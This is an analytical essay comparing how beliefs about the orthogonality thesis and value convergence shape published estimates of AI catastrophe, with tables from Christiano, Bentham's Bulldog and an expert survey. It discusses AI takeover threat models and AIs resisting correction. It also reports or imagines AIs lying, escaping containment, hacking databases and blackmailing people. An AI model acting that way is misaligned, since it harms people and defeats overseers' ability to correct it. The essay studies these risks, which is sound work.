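Aaronson's main argument is that if intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, education would help people get what they want without improving what they want, and it would be better to keep anyone with bad values ignorant. He accepts this in some cases, such as that of A. Q. Khan, who learned how to build nuclear weapons. But he thinks that, on the whole, knowledge has widened people's sympathies and helped end slavery. He also treats the Second World War as a test of the thesis, arguing that the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the best minds.

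The war is poor evidence. Many of the scientists he lists were Jews, who had reason to side with the Allies whatever their moral theory, and the Allies included Stalin. The point about education is better, but it is based on humans, who nearly all start with some concern for others that learning can extend. Education may make people kinder without having that effect on a machine that has no such concern.

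Like Müller and Cannon, Aaronson finds it odd that a paperclip maximiser would master moral philosophy yet never use it to question its own goal. The standard reply is that an agent can know what is right and not care. Aaronson grants that such an agent is possible but denies that we should expect one, so the reply doesn't refute him.

Aaronson gives a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it will play such a role in saving humanity. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century much higher than 2%, and expects AI to be involved somehow if one happens. The 2% figure originated when he wrote that he might accept a risk that high in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and some readers mistook it for his forecast.

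Aaronson also has reasons for optimism that don't depend on the thesis. AI might remain a set of tools that can no more plot against us than Windows 11 can, and powerful systems might not pursue any single goal. If the risk without convergence were 50%, his *c* would have to be 0.96 to bring it down to 2%. That seems high for a "pretty large angle", a name that suggests a modest link. In the usual geometric picture of statistics, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between them, so an angle of 80 degrees means a correlation of only 0.17, though Aaronson surely wasn't being that literal. If his *c* were 0.3, giving up the link would raise his estimate from 2% to 2.9%.

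Aaronson has since become much more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that he now wanted governments to be more cautious. He credited the change to the book and to events, including cases of AIs lying to people in pursuit of a goal. He still didn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". He was about to debate the thesis with Soares, and told a commenter that he was sceptical of its strong forms but did not think the answer was obvious. He also suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow down an AI that tried to cover the Earth with self-replicating machines.

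In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) concedes that he was wrong and Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. He cites AI agents that have escaped containment and AI solutions to famous mathematical problems. He gives no new probability and doesn't return to the orthogonality thesis. The speed of progress seems to have persuaded him more than any argument about possible minds, although lying or escaping by an AI is also some evidence about its values.

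### If there are moral truths

Aaronson calls himself "just enough of a moral realist" to think that an AI that pursued wisdom would not kill people for the iron in their blood. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues at length for what Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, the view that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover moral truths and obey them. An AI pursuing paperclips would therefore see that they aren't worth pursuing and stop.

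Bostrom used Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays to show that someone can plan well despite an irrational preference. But Bentham's Bulldog argues that if the man became fully rational, he would realise that pain is just as bad on a Tuesday and start to care about it.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks an AI is unlikely to become rational only in the narrow sense of being good at achieving its goals. An AI that could take over the world would have to reason well about many unfamiliar subjects, and it would be strange if ethics were the one exception, just as it would be strange if black holes were. The AI would also need mathematics and logic, which, like ethics, are not facts about the physical world. Bentham's Bulldog also gives human evolution as a precedent, since humans were shaped to reproduce but gained a general ability to reason that they now use to criticise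 their own instincts.

He gives little weight to the fact that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. We can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it denies, but nobody expects a superintelligence to be a creationist. To the objection that some psychopaths are intelligent, he replies that even they care about their own suffering. He adds that humans often fail to do what they have most reason to do, whereas a fully rational AI would not.

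Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. If the thesis fails only when realism is true, the other conditions for its failure must have a combined probability of about 59%, since 0.85 × 0.59 = 0.5. He also offers a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. The wager can't make extinction less likely, so it doesn't belong in a risk estimate.

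In the same post, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 8%. If he had already allowed for an even chance that the thesis is false, and assumed AI would be safe in that case, becoming certain of the thesis would double his estimate to 16%. He suggests that someone who was 99% sure of doom but finds his philosophical views plausible should come down to about 50%. Both adjustments change the risk by a factor of about two, even though he argues at length against the thesis.

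As Bostrom pointed out, a superintelligence that obeyed the true morality might still kill people. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if this were objectively good, we should not try to prevent it. He can call that outcome good, but a p(doom) that measures extinction would have to count it.

### Knowing what is right without caring

Some moral realists can accept the standard reply, because they think an agent can know moral truths without wanting to act on them. Others think that anyone who fully grasps why agony is bad will want to prevent it. In their view, an AI without that desire would have learned to talk about ethics without fully understanding it.

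The standard reply to this second group begs the question, because it assumes that an agent can know what is right without caring about it, which they deny. Describing an AI that is an expert on ethics but indifferent to it doesn't help, because they would say that the AI's understanding is incomplete.

Realists can also beg the question. One reader told Bentham's Bulldog that it is circular to assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent will be rational, if being rational already includes having sensible desires. The man in Parfit's example knows how much the pain will hurt and that Tuesday is only a label on a calendar. If his preference is irrational even though he has all the facts and his desires are consistent, then more facts and more consistency won't necessarily remove it.

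Another reader distinguished two kinds of rationality. One is weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, which is roughly intelligence, and the other is responding correctly to moral reasons, which is closer to wisdom. The reader argued that there are many consistent views of the world, and that reasoning moves a thinker towards one of them without showing which one is true, so where the thinker ends up depends on the starting point. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as make existing beliefs consistent.

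A risk estimate doesn't depend on whether an indifferent AI really understands ethics, because the AI needs only the skill at prediction and planning that Bostrom calls intelligence to threaten people. To lower the estimate, a realist has to show that systems which acquire this skill will in practice also acquire moral insight.

The comparison with mathematics doesn't show this. An AI that gets its calculus wrong will make bad predictions and can learn from them, but being wrong about whether suffering matters may never lead it to make a bad prediction. The philosopher Peter Railton has a more promising argument. If a system learns about morality in much the same way as it learns everything else, the two kinds of learning may be hard to separate, and a superintelligence would by default have some moral ability. Railton doesn't claim that this is the only way to build one, so his argument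 challenges the practical reading of the thesis but not the possibility reading.

### An estimate with no step for moral truth

The 2.6% estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, mentioned earlier, comes from Bentham's Bulldog's later review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He lists five ways to avoid catastrophe, and each probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed:

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Probability | Risk that remains |
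|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training prevents catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Value convergence, if it enters anywhere, should enter in the second step. His reasons for that 70% are all about training. He says that developers reward the behaviour they like, that the resulting models have mostly been friendly, and that developers, unlike evolution, are deliberately trying to produce good motives. He doesn't mention moral truth. Going by these reasons, setting *c* to 0 would leave the total at 2.6%. Even if the whole 70% reflected a belief in convergence, removing the step would raise the total only to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 8.6%.

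The longest reply on the Effective Altruism Forum doesn't dispute his view of orthogonality either. Its author, Max Harms, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could be lethal. He thinks the estimate counts the same evidence twice, because the third step assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet its reasons for hope include reinforcement learning and training in many environments.

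Harms also doubts that training an AI on human approval would teach it good values. For example, slaveholders who rewarded an AI for answers they liked would get an AI that argued for slavery. This is the only point in the exchange where the orthogonality thesis could matter a great deal, because a moral realist could answer that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realize slavery is wrong despite its training. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't use that answer to support his estimate.

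On the fourth step, Harms points out that people would have to notice a frightening AI, unite against it, defeat it and then ban the technology more or less permanently. The AI would also have to do something frightening, which makes five conditions. At 80% each, they have a combined chance of about 33%. Using 33% instead of 60% raises the total to about 4%. Also lowering each of the two alignment steps from 70% to 30%, purely as an illustration, raises it to 24%. That is nine times the original estimate, and none of these changes requires a different view of moral truth.

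### Can an AI without values tell what matters?

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a language model picks up human values along with human knowledge, and that it could not be intelligent without them.

His argument starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing what one can safely ignore. A chess game with 60 turns and about 30 possible moves at each could go in about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, far too many to examine. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. Animals cope because their values direct their attention to food and danger. Language models narrow the options by continuing a text as a human writer plausibly would, and human writers mostly recommend acceptable things.

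If asked to maximise paperclip production, such a model would suggest machinery and materials. Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips would lack this filter. It would have to list every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, and work out a response to each, which would take forever.

The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to direct its attention, but not that doing so requires decency. Chess programs learn which moves are worth examining without learning any ethics, and they beat every human despite the 10<sup>88</sup> possible games. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn that power cuts matter more than sunspots. The only values it would need are preferences for some outcomes over others, which it already has.

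A weaker version is more plausible. Human writing may be the cheapest source of a general sense of what matters, so companies may keep using it and keep passing on human values to their models. That would count against the practical reading for as long as they did so. But training on human writing does not filter out every harmful plan, as Heylighen acknowledges. He warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he wants developers to train models not to do this.

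Heylighen claims that the same learned patterns produce both a model's factual answers and its choices, not that the model discovers a moral truth and then obeys it. One could reply here too that a model can write "killing innocent people is wrong" without this affecting its choices. The reply therefore doesn't beg the question against him, but it needs evidence about whether models act on the values they express.

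Heylighen separately claims that language models have no goals of their own. Like LeCun, he traces the desire to dominate to evolution. He adds that a language model doesn't have to keep itself alive, that its users supply its goals, and that companies select models for usefulness, which is more likely to make them servile than domineering. Like LeCun's argument, this one relies on a form of the orthogonality thesis, since Heylighen says that humanlike reasoning does not imply a humanlike desire for power. He can hold both views if models absorb people's judgements about what is good without absorbing their drives, but he can't treat intelligence and motivation as inseparable in general.

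Heylighen dismisses fears of a selfish AI that wants to rule mainly because he thinks AI would lack drives. This reason doesn't rebut the argument from instrumental convergence, which requires no such drives. To rebut that, he needs his weaker argument, the one about relevance. He also expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns in an unpredictable world, which would lower *m* whatever an AI's values were. He gives no probability of catastrophe, so we can't calculate how much of his confidence depends on each claim.

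### Estimates that put a number on convergence

Liam Robins's *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025) gives a low estimate that he has since abandoned. His 2026 sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives the earlier figure as 3.38%. In both, he considers eleven claims that might save humanity if true, including "Intelligence yields moral goodness".

Robins became more doubtful about that claim during the year. He had moved away from moral realism, and AI systems had become more intelligent while still doing things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into databases. He calls this evidence fairly weak. His increased doubt made little difference to his final figure. Multiplying his probabilities gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026. In 2025 he cut the result more than tenfold because earlier predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters gave low estimates, and AI developers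 and officials did not seem alarmed. In 2026 he kept only the adjustment for superforecasters and reduced their weight from 80% to 60%. These changes caused most of the rise in his final figure.

His other figures limit how much the claim about moral goodness could matter. He gives people a 30% chance of identifying and stopping a misaligned AI. If the steps simply multiply, the risk without the moral goodness step is at most 70%, so that step must have a probability of no more than about 40%. Ruling out moral goodness would raise his 42% to at most 70%, and his overall estimate from 17% to at most 29%. If he ignored the superforecasters instead, his overall estimate would rise to 42%.

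*Universal Alignment*, an unsigned online summary that carries little authority, gives the orthogonality thesis a 20–60% chance of being correct and puts p(doom) at about 25%. It attributes the 25% to maximum uncertainty about whether advanced AI is feasible and whether it would be aligned. This looks like 50% × 50%, in which case doubts about the thesis don't affect the total. If AI were safe whenever the thesis was false, a 20% credence in the thesis would cap the risk at 20%, so a total of 25% at that end of the range requires that AI could still be dangerous when the thesis is false. The summary suggests only that limits on an AI's possible goals would make alignment simpler, not that they would make AI safe.

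## High estimates and the convergence their authors grant

Several people with high risk estimates agree with critics of the orthogonality thesis that intelligence affects an agent's values. They are still worried because they don't expect the effect to favour humans, or to favour them enough. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the thesis, but they don't think it is what makes disaster likely.

### From possible to nearly certain

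The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Gyges traces this whole claim to interpretations of the orthogonality thesis. The claim is conditional, so it isn't a p(doom). Someone who accepts it completely but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that governments will prevent superintelligence could arrive at a p(doom) of 67%.

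Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the thesis in *Orthogonality*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a dialogue between birdlike aliens who feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones, and would still feel this way if they became more intelligent. They also repeat Yudkowsky's argument about people who are paid to make paperclips, but replace the paperclips with tiny titanium cubes.

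Yudkowsky and Soares add that the orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how hard it is to create an AI with a particular objective. They use it to answer people who think a superintelligence would find a pointless goal too stupid to pursue. On Arbital, Yudkowsky likewise writes that the thesis "says nothing about" which kind of AI a researcher would want to build. Gyges may be right about how some readers reason from the thesis to doom, but Yudkowsky and Soares rely on further claims.

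One of these is that training will not produce the goals developers intend. They write in their summary of the book's fourth chapter that the only preferences gradient descent instils unusually easily are complex, weird and unintended ones. They say this point is unrelated to the orthogonality thesis. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to have many conflicting impulses and no clear goal, so that their eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve those conflicts. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes in an essay, thinks reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An AI that is wrong about the strength of a bridge will find out when the bridge falls, but nothing similar happens to an AI whose goals fit its developers' wishes in every test and differ elsewhere.

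Yudkowsky and Soares also think that human values are a small target and that developers will not get a second try. These claims depend on each other, because if people could keep correcting an AI, its goals would not have to be exactly right. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes two kinds of AI. One wants just what people would want on reflection and could safely run the future without supervision. The other, a "corrigible" AI, wants something else but lets people correct it. He thinks corrigibility is hard to achieve because nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction.

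An estimate close to 100% requires great confidence in every claim it depends on. Suppose that catastrophe requires four things to be true: capability alone doesn't bring safe values, training misses its target, a miss is fatal, and nobody can correct it afterwards. If each has a probability of 90%, given the ones before it, the probability of all four is about 66%. For that probability to reach 95%, each must average nearly 99%. The first claim is the practical reading of the thesis. Someone with an estimate of 95% can allow at most a 5% chance that it is false, but proving it true would not settle the other three.

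Reviewers have mostly questioned the other claims. A Lawfare review concludes that the book's case depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research praised the book's explanation of misalignment. But he thought it left out critical counterarguments, mainly because he expects the world to change in important ways before superintelligence arrives.

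### How small a target are human values?

Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the future. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. An AI that didn't care about consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing machines that feel nothing.

The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart", the idea that two measures can agree in ordinary cases and diverge at the extremes. He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander about the trains around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, passengers can take either the Red Line or the Green Line. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should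 give to charity, but Alexander suggests that at the extremes the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer would have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

A superintelligence could search an enormous range of outcomes for the one that scores highest on its own measure. If that measure is slightly wrong, the outcome it picks might be no better by human standards than a random arrangement of matter.

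Carlsmith points out that this argument counts against other humans too. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or a pleasant life in a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard they are close to paperclip maximisers. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering, which an empty universe would achieve. Human minds are also tangles of impulses. Carlsmith calls the idea that everyone would agree after enough reflection a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. Without that hypothesis, a person could not even trust their own future self, who might have read a book or fallen in love since.

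He thinks that a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they had that much power, which would mean that some differences in values are survivable. He doesn't conclude from this that values aren't fragile. He also mentions Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific changes, such as removing boredom altogether, which are weak evidence about small errors in general. The argument also assumes that a single agent takes control of everything and pushes its goals to the limit. A small error would matter less if power remained divided, or if the AI wanted only a limited amount of anything.

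Fragility is also mainly a claim about how good the future would be. A future could lack most of what people value and still have people in it, so the claim that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone needs a separate argument.

### Whether an AI would spare people

Soares gives that argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI that is completely indifferent to people could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze. The AI would also have reason to stop humanity from building a rival superintelligence. He compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car and which survive because some people like them.

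An AI that liked people even slightly might therefore leave them alone. Soares replies that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that survives greater intelligence and reflection, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He refers readers to the orthogonality thesis and the fragility of value for his reasons. The possibility reading can't support his claim, because an indifferent AI could exist even if a slightly caring one were easy to create. Soares needs something closer to the independence reading, or a separate argument about training.

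Christiano disputes this point in a comment on the post. He estimates that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable would probably delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is around $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods and avoiding harm to strangers. Even a slight preference for or against humans would therefore outweigh the gain in resources.

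He thinks such preferences are fairly likely. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know, and they devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. If an AI's values are as messy as Soares expects, at least one of their many parts could easily be kind. Training puts little pressure on an AI to lose a trace of kindness, and it often rewards imitating kind people.

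One objection is that every species may regard its own peculiarities as natural. Humans like art, for example, but that would be a poor reason to expect AIs to like it. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will be kind, so the question does not come from unusual human tastes.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents that helped to make humans kind, such as their need to exchange favours and their use of empathy to understand each other. In the bird dialogue, one character suspects that love and friendship arise in quite a few evolved species, but is less hopeful about machines. Christiano draws the opposite lesson from the list, arguing that if so many separate causes can produce kindness, other minds probably have some of them or similar ones. He accepts one argument for pessimism, that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly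 stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever. An AI that repeatedly did worse because it was kind would eventually lose its kindness.

Soares answers that there are many ways to care about weaker creatures and few of them would turn out well for us. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves. Humans don't simply satisfy other creatures' preferences either. If he could help fish, Soares says, he would rather help them grow into beings that understand friendship. Christiano thinks ordinary people would try something else if they saw that the fish hated their help. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects kindness towards existing people to disappear as an AI reflects, because the AI may prefer to create better versions of them.

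The exchange made Soares slightly more open to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and change them in ways it preferred. Both sides have little evidence beyond the single example of humans, which weakly supports Christiano's hope and gives even less support to near certainty that an AI would care about people less than one part in a trillion.

If Christiano is right, the independence reading is false, because the minds that training produces are far more likely to be a little kind than minds with goals drawn at random from all possible goals. The practical reading could still be true, since an AI that spares people after taking over their world does not have good values in any ordinary sense.

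### Separating takeover from death

In 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war, as AI transforms the world | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future, including all of the above | 46% |

The last three figures cover the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and he expects nearly all of the takeover risk in that period. The 46% also includes a 15% chance of other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. He warned that the numbers change from day to day and have about half a significant figure. Depending on the definition, his p(doom) could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%.

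Christiano's belief that AIs might be slightly kind mainly affects the 11%. If he became certain that they would be completely indifferent, that figure could double to 22%, but the chances of takeover and of an irreversibly damaged future would stay the same. Certainty that AIs would care a little would not reduce the 11% to zero, since he considers pure indifference a less likely cause of death than any of three others: AIs fighting each other, a weak AI killing people in order to win, and an AI wanting something incompatible with human survival. If these four causes don't overlap and there are no others, ruling out indifference would remove less than a quarter of the 11%.

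Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the probability of literal extinction at about 25%. He thinks there is roughly an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, which might come from their own preferences or from aliens or other powerful beings who would reward them for it. A small motive might still not be enough to save people, for example if rival AIs were racing to expand or if the AIs never acted on such a minor priority. He puts the risk of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, with another 5% from the takeover itself and 4% from AIs that actively want to kill people.

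A reader who agreed with Greenblatt's reasoning gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI that took over would care about people even a little, and only a 1% chance that training would make it care. The reader argued that training good enough to produce real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover.

This disagreement has a large effect on estimates of extinction. Suppose two people both put the chance of takeover at 95%. If one uses Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover, their estimate of extinction is 24%. If the other gives an AI only a 15% chance of caring, and assumes that any AI that doesn't care kills everyone, their estimate is at least 81%. The two would still agree about the practical reading of the orthogonality thesis, the difficulty of alignment and who would win. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements on this point shouldn't change what people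 do, because a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived it.

### Values that change with intelligence

Jessica Taylor, a former Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher, rejects the idea that an agent's beliefs improve with intelligence while its values stay fixed. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she calls values "orthogonal" if they don't depend on intelligence and "diagonal" if they converge on a single point as intelligence grows. She thinks real agents' values are "oblique", meaning that they shift as the agents become more intelligent, but not all towards the same point.

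Taylor argues that an agent has to express its goals in terms of what it thinks exists. A goal about paperclips makes sense to a mind that divides the world into everyday objects. A mind with a much deeper theory of physics would have to translate the goal into new concepts, and Taylor doubts that a correct translation always exists. She also observes that people who think hard about ethics tend to notice symmetries, such as between one person's interests and another's, and then change what they value.

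In another argument, Taylor shows mathematically that a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values, so that its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a farmer thinks that wet and dry summers are equally likely. Rice is worth 3 to her in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, and wheat is worth 2 in a dry summer and nothing in a wet one. Rice has an expected value of 1.5 and wheat of 1, so she plants rice. A second farmer thinks a wet summer is twice as likely as a dry one, but cares half as much about what happens in wet summers. For her, rice is worth ⅔ × 1.5 = 1 and wheat is worth ⅓ × 2 = ⅔. Both farmers prefer rice by the same ratio, and they would agree about any other crop. An observer couldn't tell from their choices which of them has the more accurate beliefs and which has the stranger values. Since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, Taylor doubts that it has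 no effect on values.

The example shows that an observer can't always separate an agent's beliefs from its values, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks a separate internal goal. Taylor considers this argument weaker than another, that only fairly intelligent agents can have consistent preferences. The stronger argument is a good objection to the no-extra-difficulty reading, but it implies little about what those preferences will be.

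Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what the number measures. One reader guessed 60 degrees. Aaronson took some comfort even from a large angle, but Taylor's tiny one is not reassuring, because a strong link between intelligence and values can lead away from human values as easily as towards them. She says that obliqueness doesn't make superintelligences morally good.

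Her view could even make the outlook worse. She thinks a superintelligence can't be aligned with humans' current values, because those values would not survive the change in concepts. In the earlier formula, *c* would not rise, but *m* might, because developers would have less influence over where an AI's values ended up. Taylor compares this to steering a boat in a strong current. Yet she doesn't consider aligning a superintelligence with human values a priority, and she opposes more AI regulation. A reader replied that alignment would be as important as ever if superintelligences could still end up with different values and only some of these were acceptable to humans.

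### Convergence on intelligence itself

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that values converge on intelligence. An agent may at first seek knowledge and power as means to something else, but Land expects it to come to value them for their own sake. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by a writer called lumpenspace, develops this idea into an argument about competition.

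Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a paperclip maximiser could exist, but disputes the expectation that an AI which keeps improving itself would keep a trivial goal it picked up in training. Such an AI would have to preserve the idea of a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changed radically. It would also have to keep valuing paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wanted intelligence for its own sake would have none of these constraints and should eventually win.

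Lumpenspace also argues from human history that evolution gave people urges to explore the next valley and compete for status, and that with enough intelligence these urges turned into particle physics and space rockets. If general intelligence changed human drives this much, it would be odd for a far more intelligent machine to keep a goal as simple as a bacterium's.

The paperclip maximiser might win before competition could eliminate it. Lumpenspace calls this the real crux and concedes that it isn't impossible, but replies that a victorious AI would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't predict, so it could never stop needing more intelligence. That reply is weak because an AI can always need intelligence without valuing it as an end. A paperclip maximiser that had already destroyed its rivals could also survive being a little inefficient.

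Some readers thought Lumpenspace's essay attacked a view that nobody holds. One pointed out that the difficulty of keeping a goal stable through self-improvement is a central reason alignment researchers worry. Another said that even Yudkowsky's strong version of the thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and that some goals are obviously more likely than others to emerge from competition. The essay's argument therefore counts against the independence reading, and perhaps against a strong practical prediction about paperclips, but it does little to weaken the no-extra-difficulty reading it is supposed to refute.

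Readers also questioned whether competition favours intelligence so strongly, since ants are extremely successful and huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with humans for control of the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Another reader observed that physics students keep their taste in art and interest in sex after a course on quantum mechanics, so a new picture of reality doesn't always change what someone wants. A third replied that losing belief in God can change a person's wants a great deal. There are also endless kinds of mathematics and endless ways to become more intelligent, so minds may not converge as they become more intelligent.

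The essay lists observations that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their original training targets through large changes in their understanding, or AIs with narrow goals that regularly beat those seeking intelligence. It contains no measurements of either.

Even if lumpenspace is right, people would not be safe. Lumpenspace allows in the essay that a superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive", and denied in the comments that peaceful coexistence was likely. An AI that valued its own growth above everything would want resources directly, so the argument for power-seeking would no longer need instrumental convergence. On Arbital, Yudkowsky's examples of views that contradict the orthogonality thesis include the idea that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival, which would still be terrible for people.

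### Which kinds of convergence lower an estimate

Christiano's figures can illustrate how the different kinds of convergence affect the risk. The starting points are his 22% for takeover and 11% for a takeover that kills most people. The calculation assumes that he had made no allowance for safe values arising from capability alone:

| Kind of convergence | Takeover | Most people die in a takeover |
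|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance that capability brings values safe for humans in time | 11% | 5.5% |
| Certainty that AIs care slightly about existing people | 22% | About 8–11% |
| Values shift with intelligence in no particular direction | 22% or more | Unclear |
| AIs come to value only intelligence and their own growth | 22% or more | 22% or more |

Only values that stop an AI from taking power lower both figures. Slight concern for people lowers only the second, and would lower it much more for someone like Soares, who assumes AIs won't care at all. Convergence on intelligence would probably raise the second figure, because it would remove the slight kindness that Christiano hopes for. In the competition lumpenspace describes, an AI that used even a little of its resources to protect people would be at a slight disadvantage.

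The result also depends on whether an estimate counts deaths or lost value. Lumpenspace doubts that a universe without humans would be worthless, since other minds could still produce understanding and beauty. Someone who agrees and defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of most of the future's value might lower their estimate after reading Land, even if they still expect everyone to die.

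## What surveys and studies of expert disagreement found

The essays and estimates discussed so far come from people who chose to argue about AI risk in public. Studies of wider groups could show whether the orthogonality thesis also divides other experts. To test whether it explains their different risk estimates, researchers would need to ask them what they think of the thesis, how likely they consider a catastrophe, and how much changing their mind about the thesis would change that estimate. Three studies of why experts disagree did not ask about the thesis, so their evidence is indirect.

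### A survey of 111 AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers on the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. People who already cared about AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

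Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, then reworded the nine most common as the survey's statements. The objection that an intelligent AI would have good values was not among the nine, which is weak evidence that few AI researchers rely on it. Some interviewees may still have raised it, but not often enough for it to be included.

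Two of the statements come close to the thesis, but a person could give any answer to either and still accept every reading of it. Among respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", which concerns whether AIs will have goals at all rather than which goals they could have. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is closer to instrumental convergence.

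One respondent did use the word "orthogonal" when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, writing that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that language models have no motivations of their own. Like LeCun, this respondent saw the separation of intelligence from motivation as a reason for calm.

The average ratings differ between professions, but much more on some statements than on others:

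| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
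| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by more than 1.6 points on whether people can turn off a misbehaving AI, but by only about half a point on whether AIs will have goals, and by less on self-preservation. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about timing and control than about what an AI would want. The comparison is fragile because apparently only seven safety researchers answered these questions, as their averages are all multiples of one-seventh.

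Field also found that the answers formed two clusters. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, respondents who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that AIs would have no goals and that people could switch them off. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster, respondents who expected self-preservation drives also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. These correlations can't show which belief came first, because someone might decide that the whole subject is silly and then agree with every statement that fits that view.

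Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research, and supports this partly with figures on instrumental convergence, which the paper reports inconsistently. The abstract gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of the concept, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A table shows that 37% knew at least a little about it. The table groups the other 63% together, combining people who had only heard of the concept with people who never had, so the share who had heard of it is at least 37% and could be much higher.

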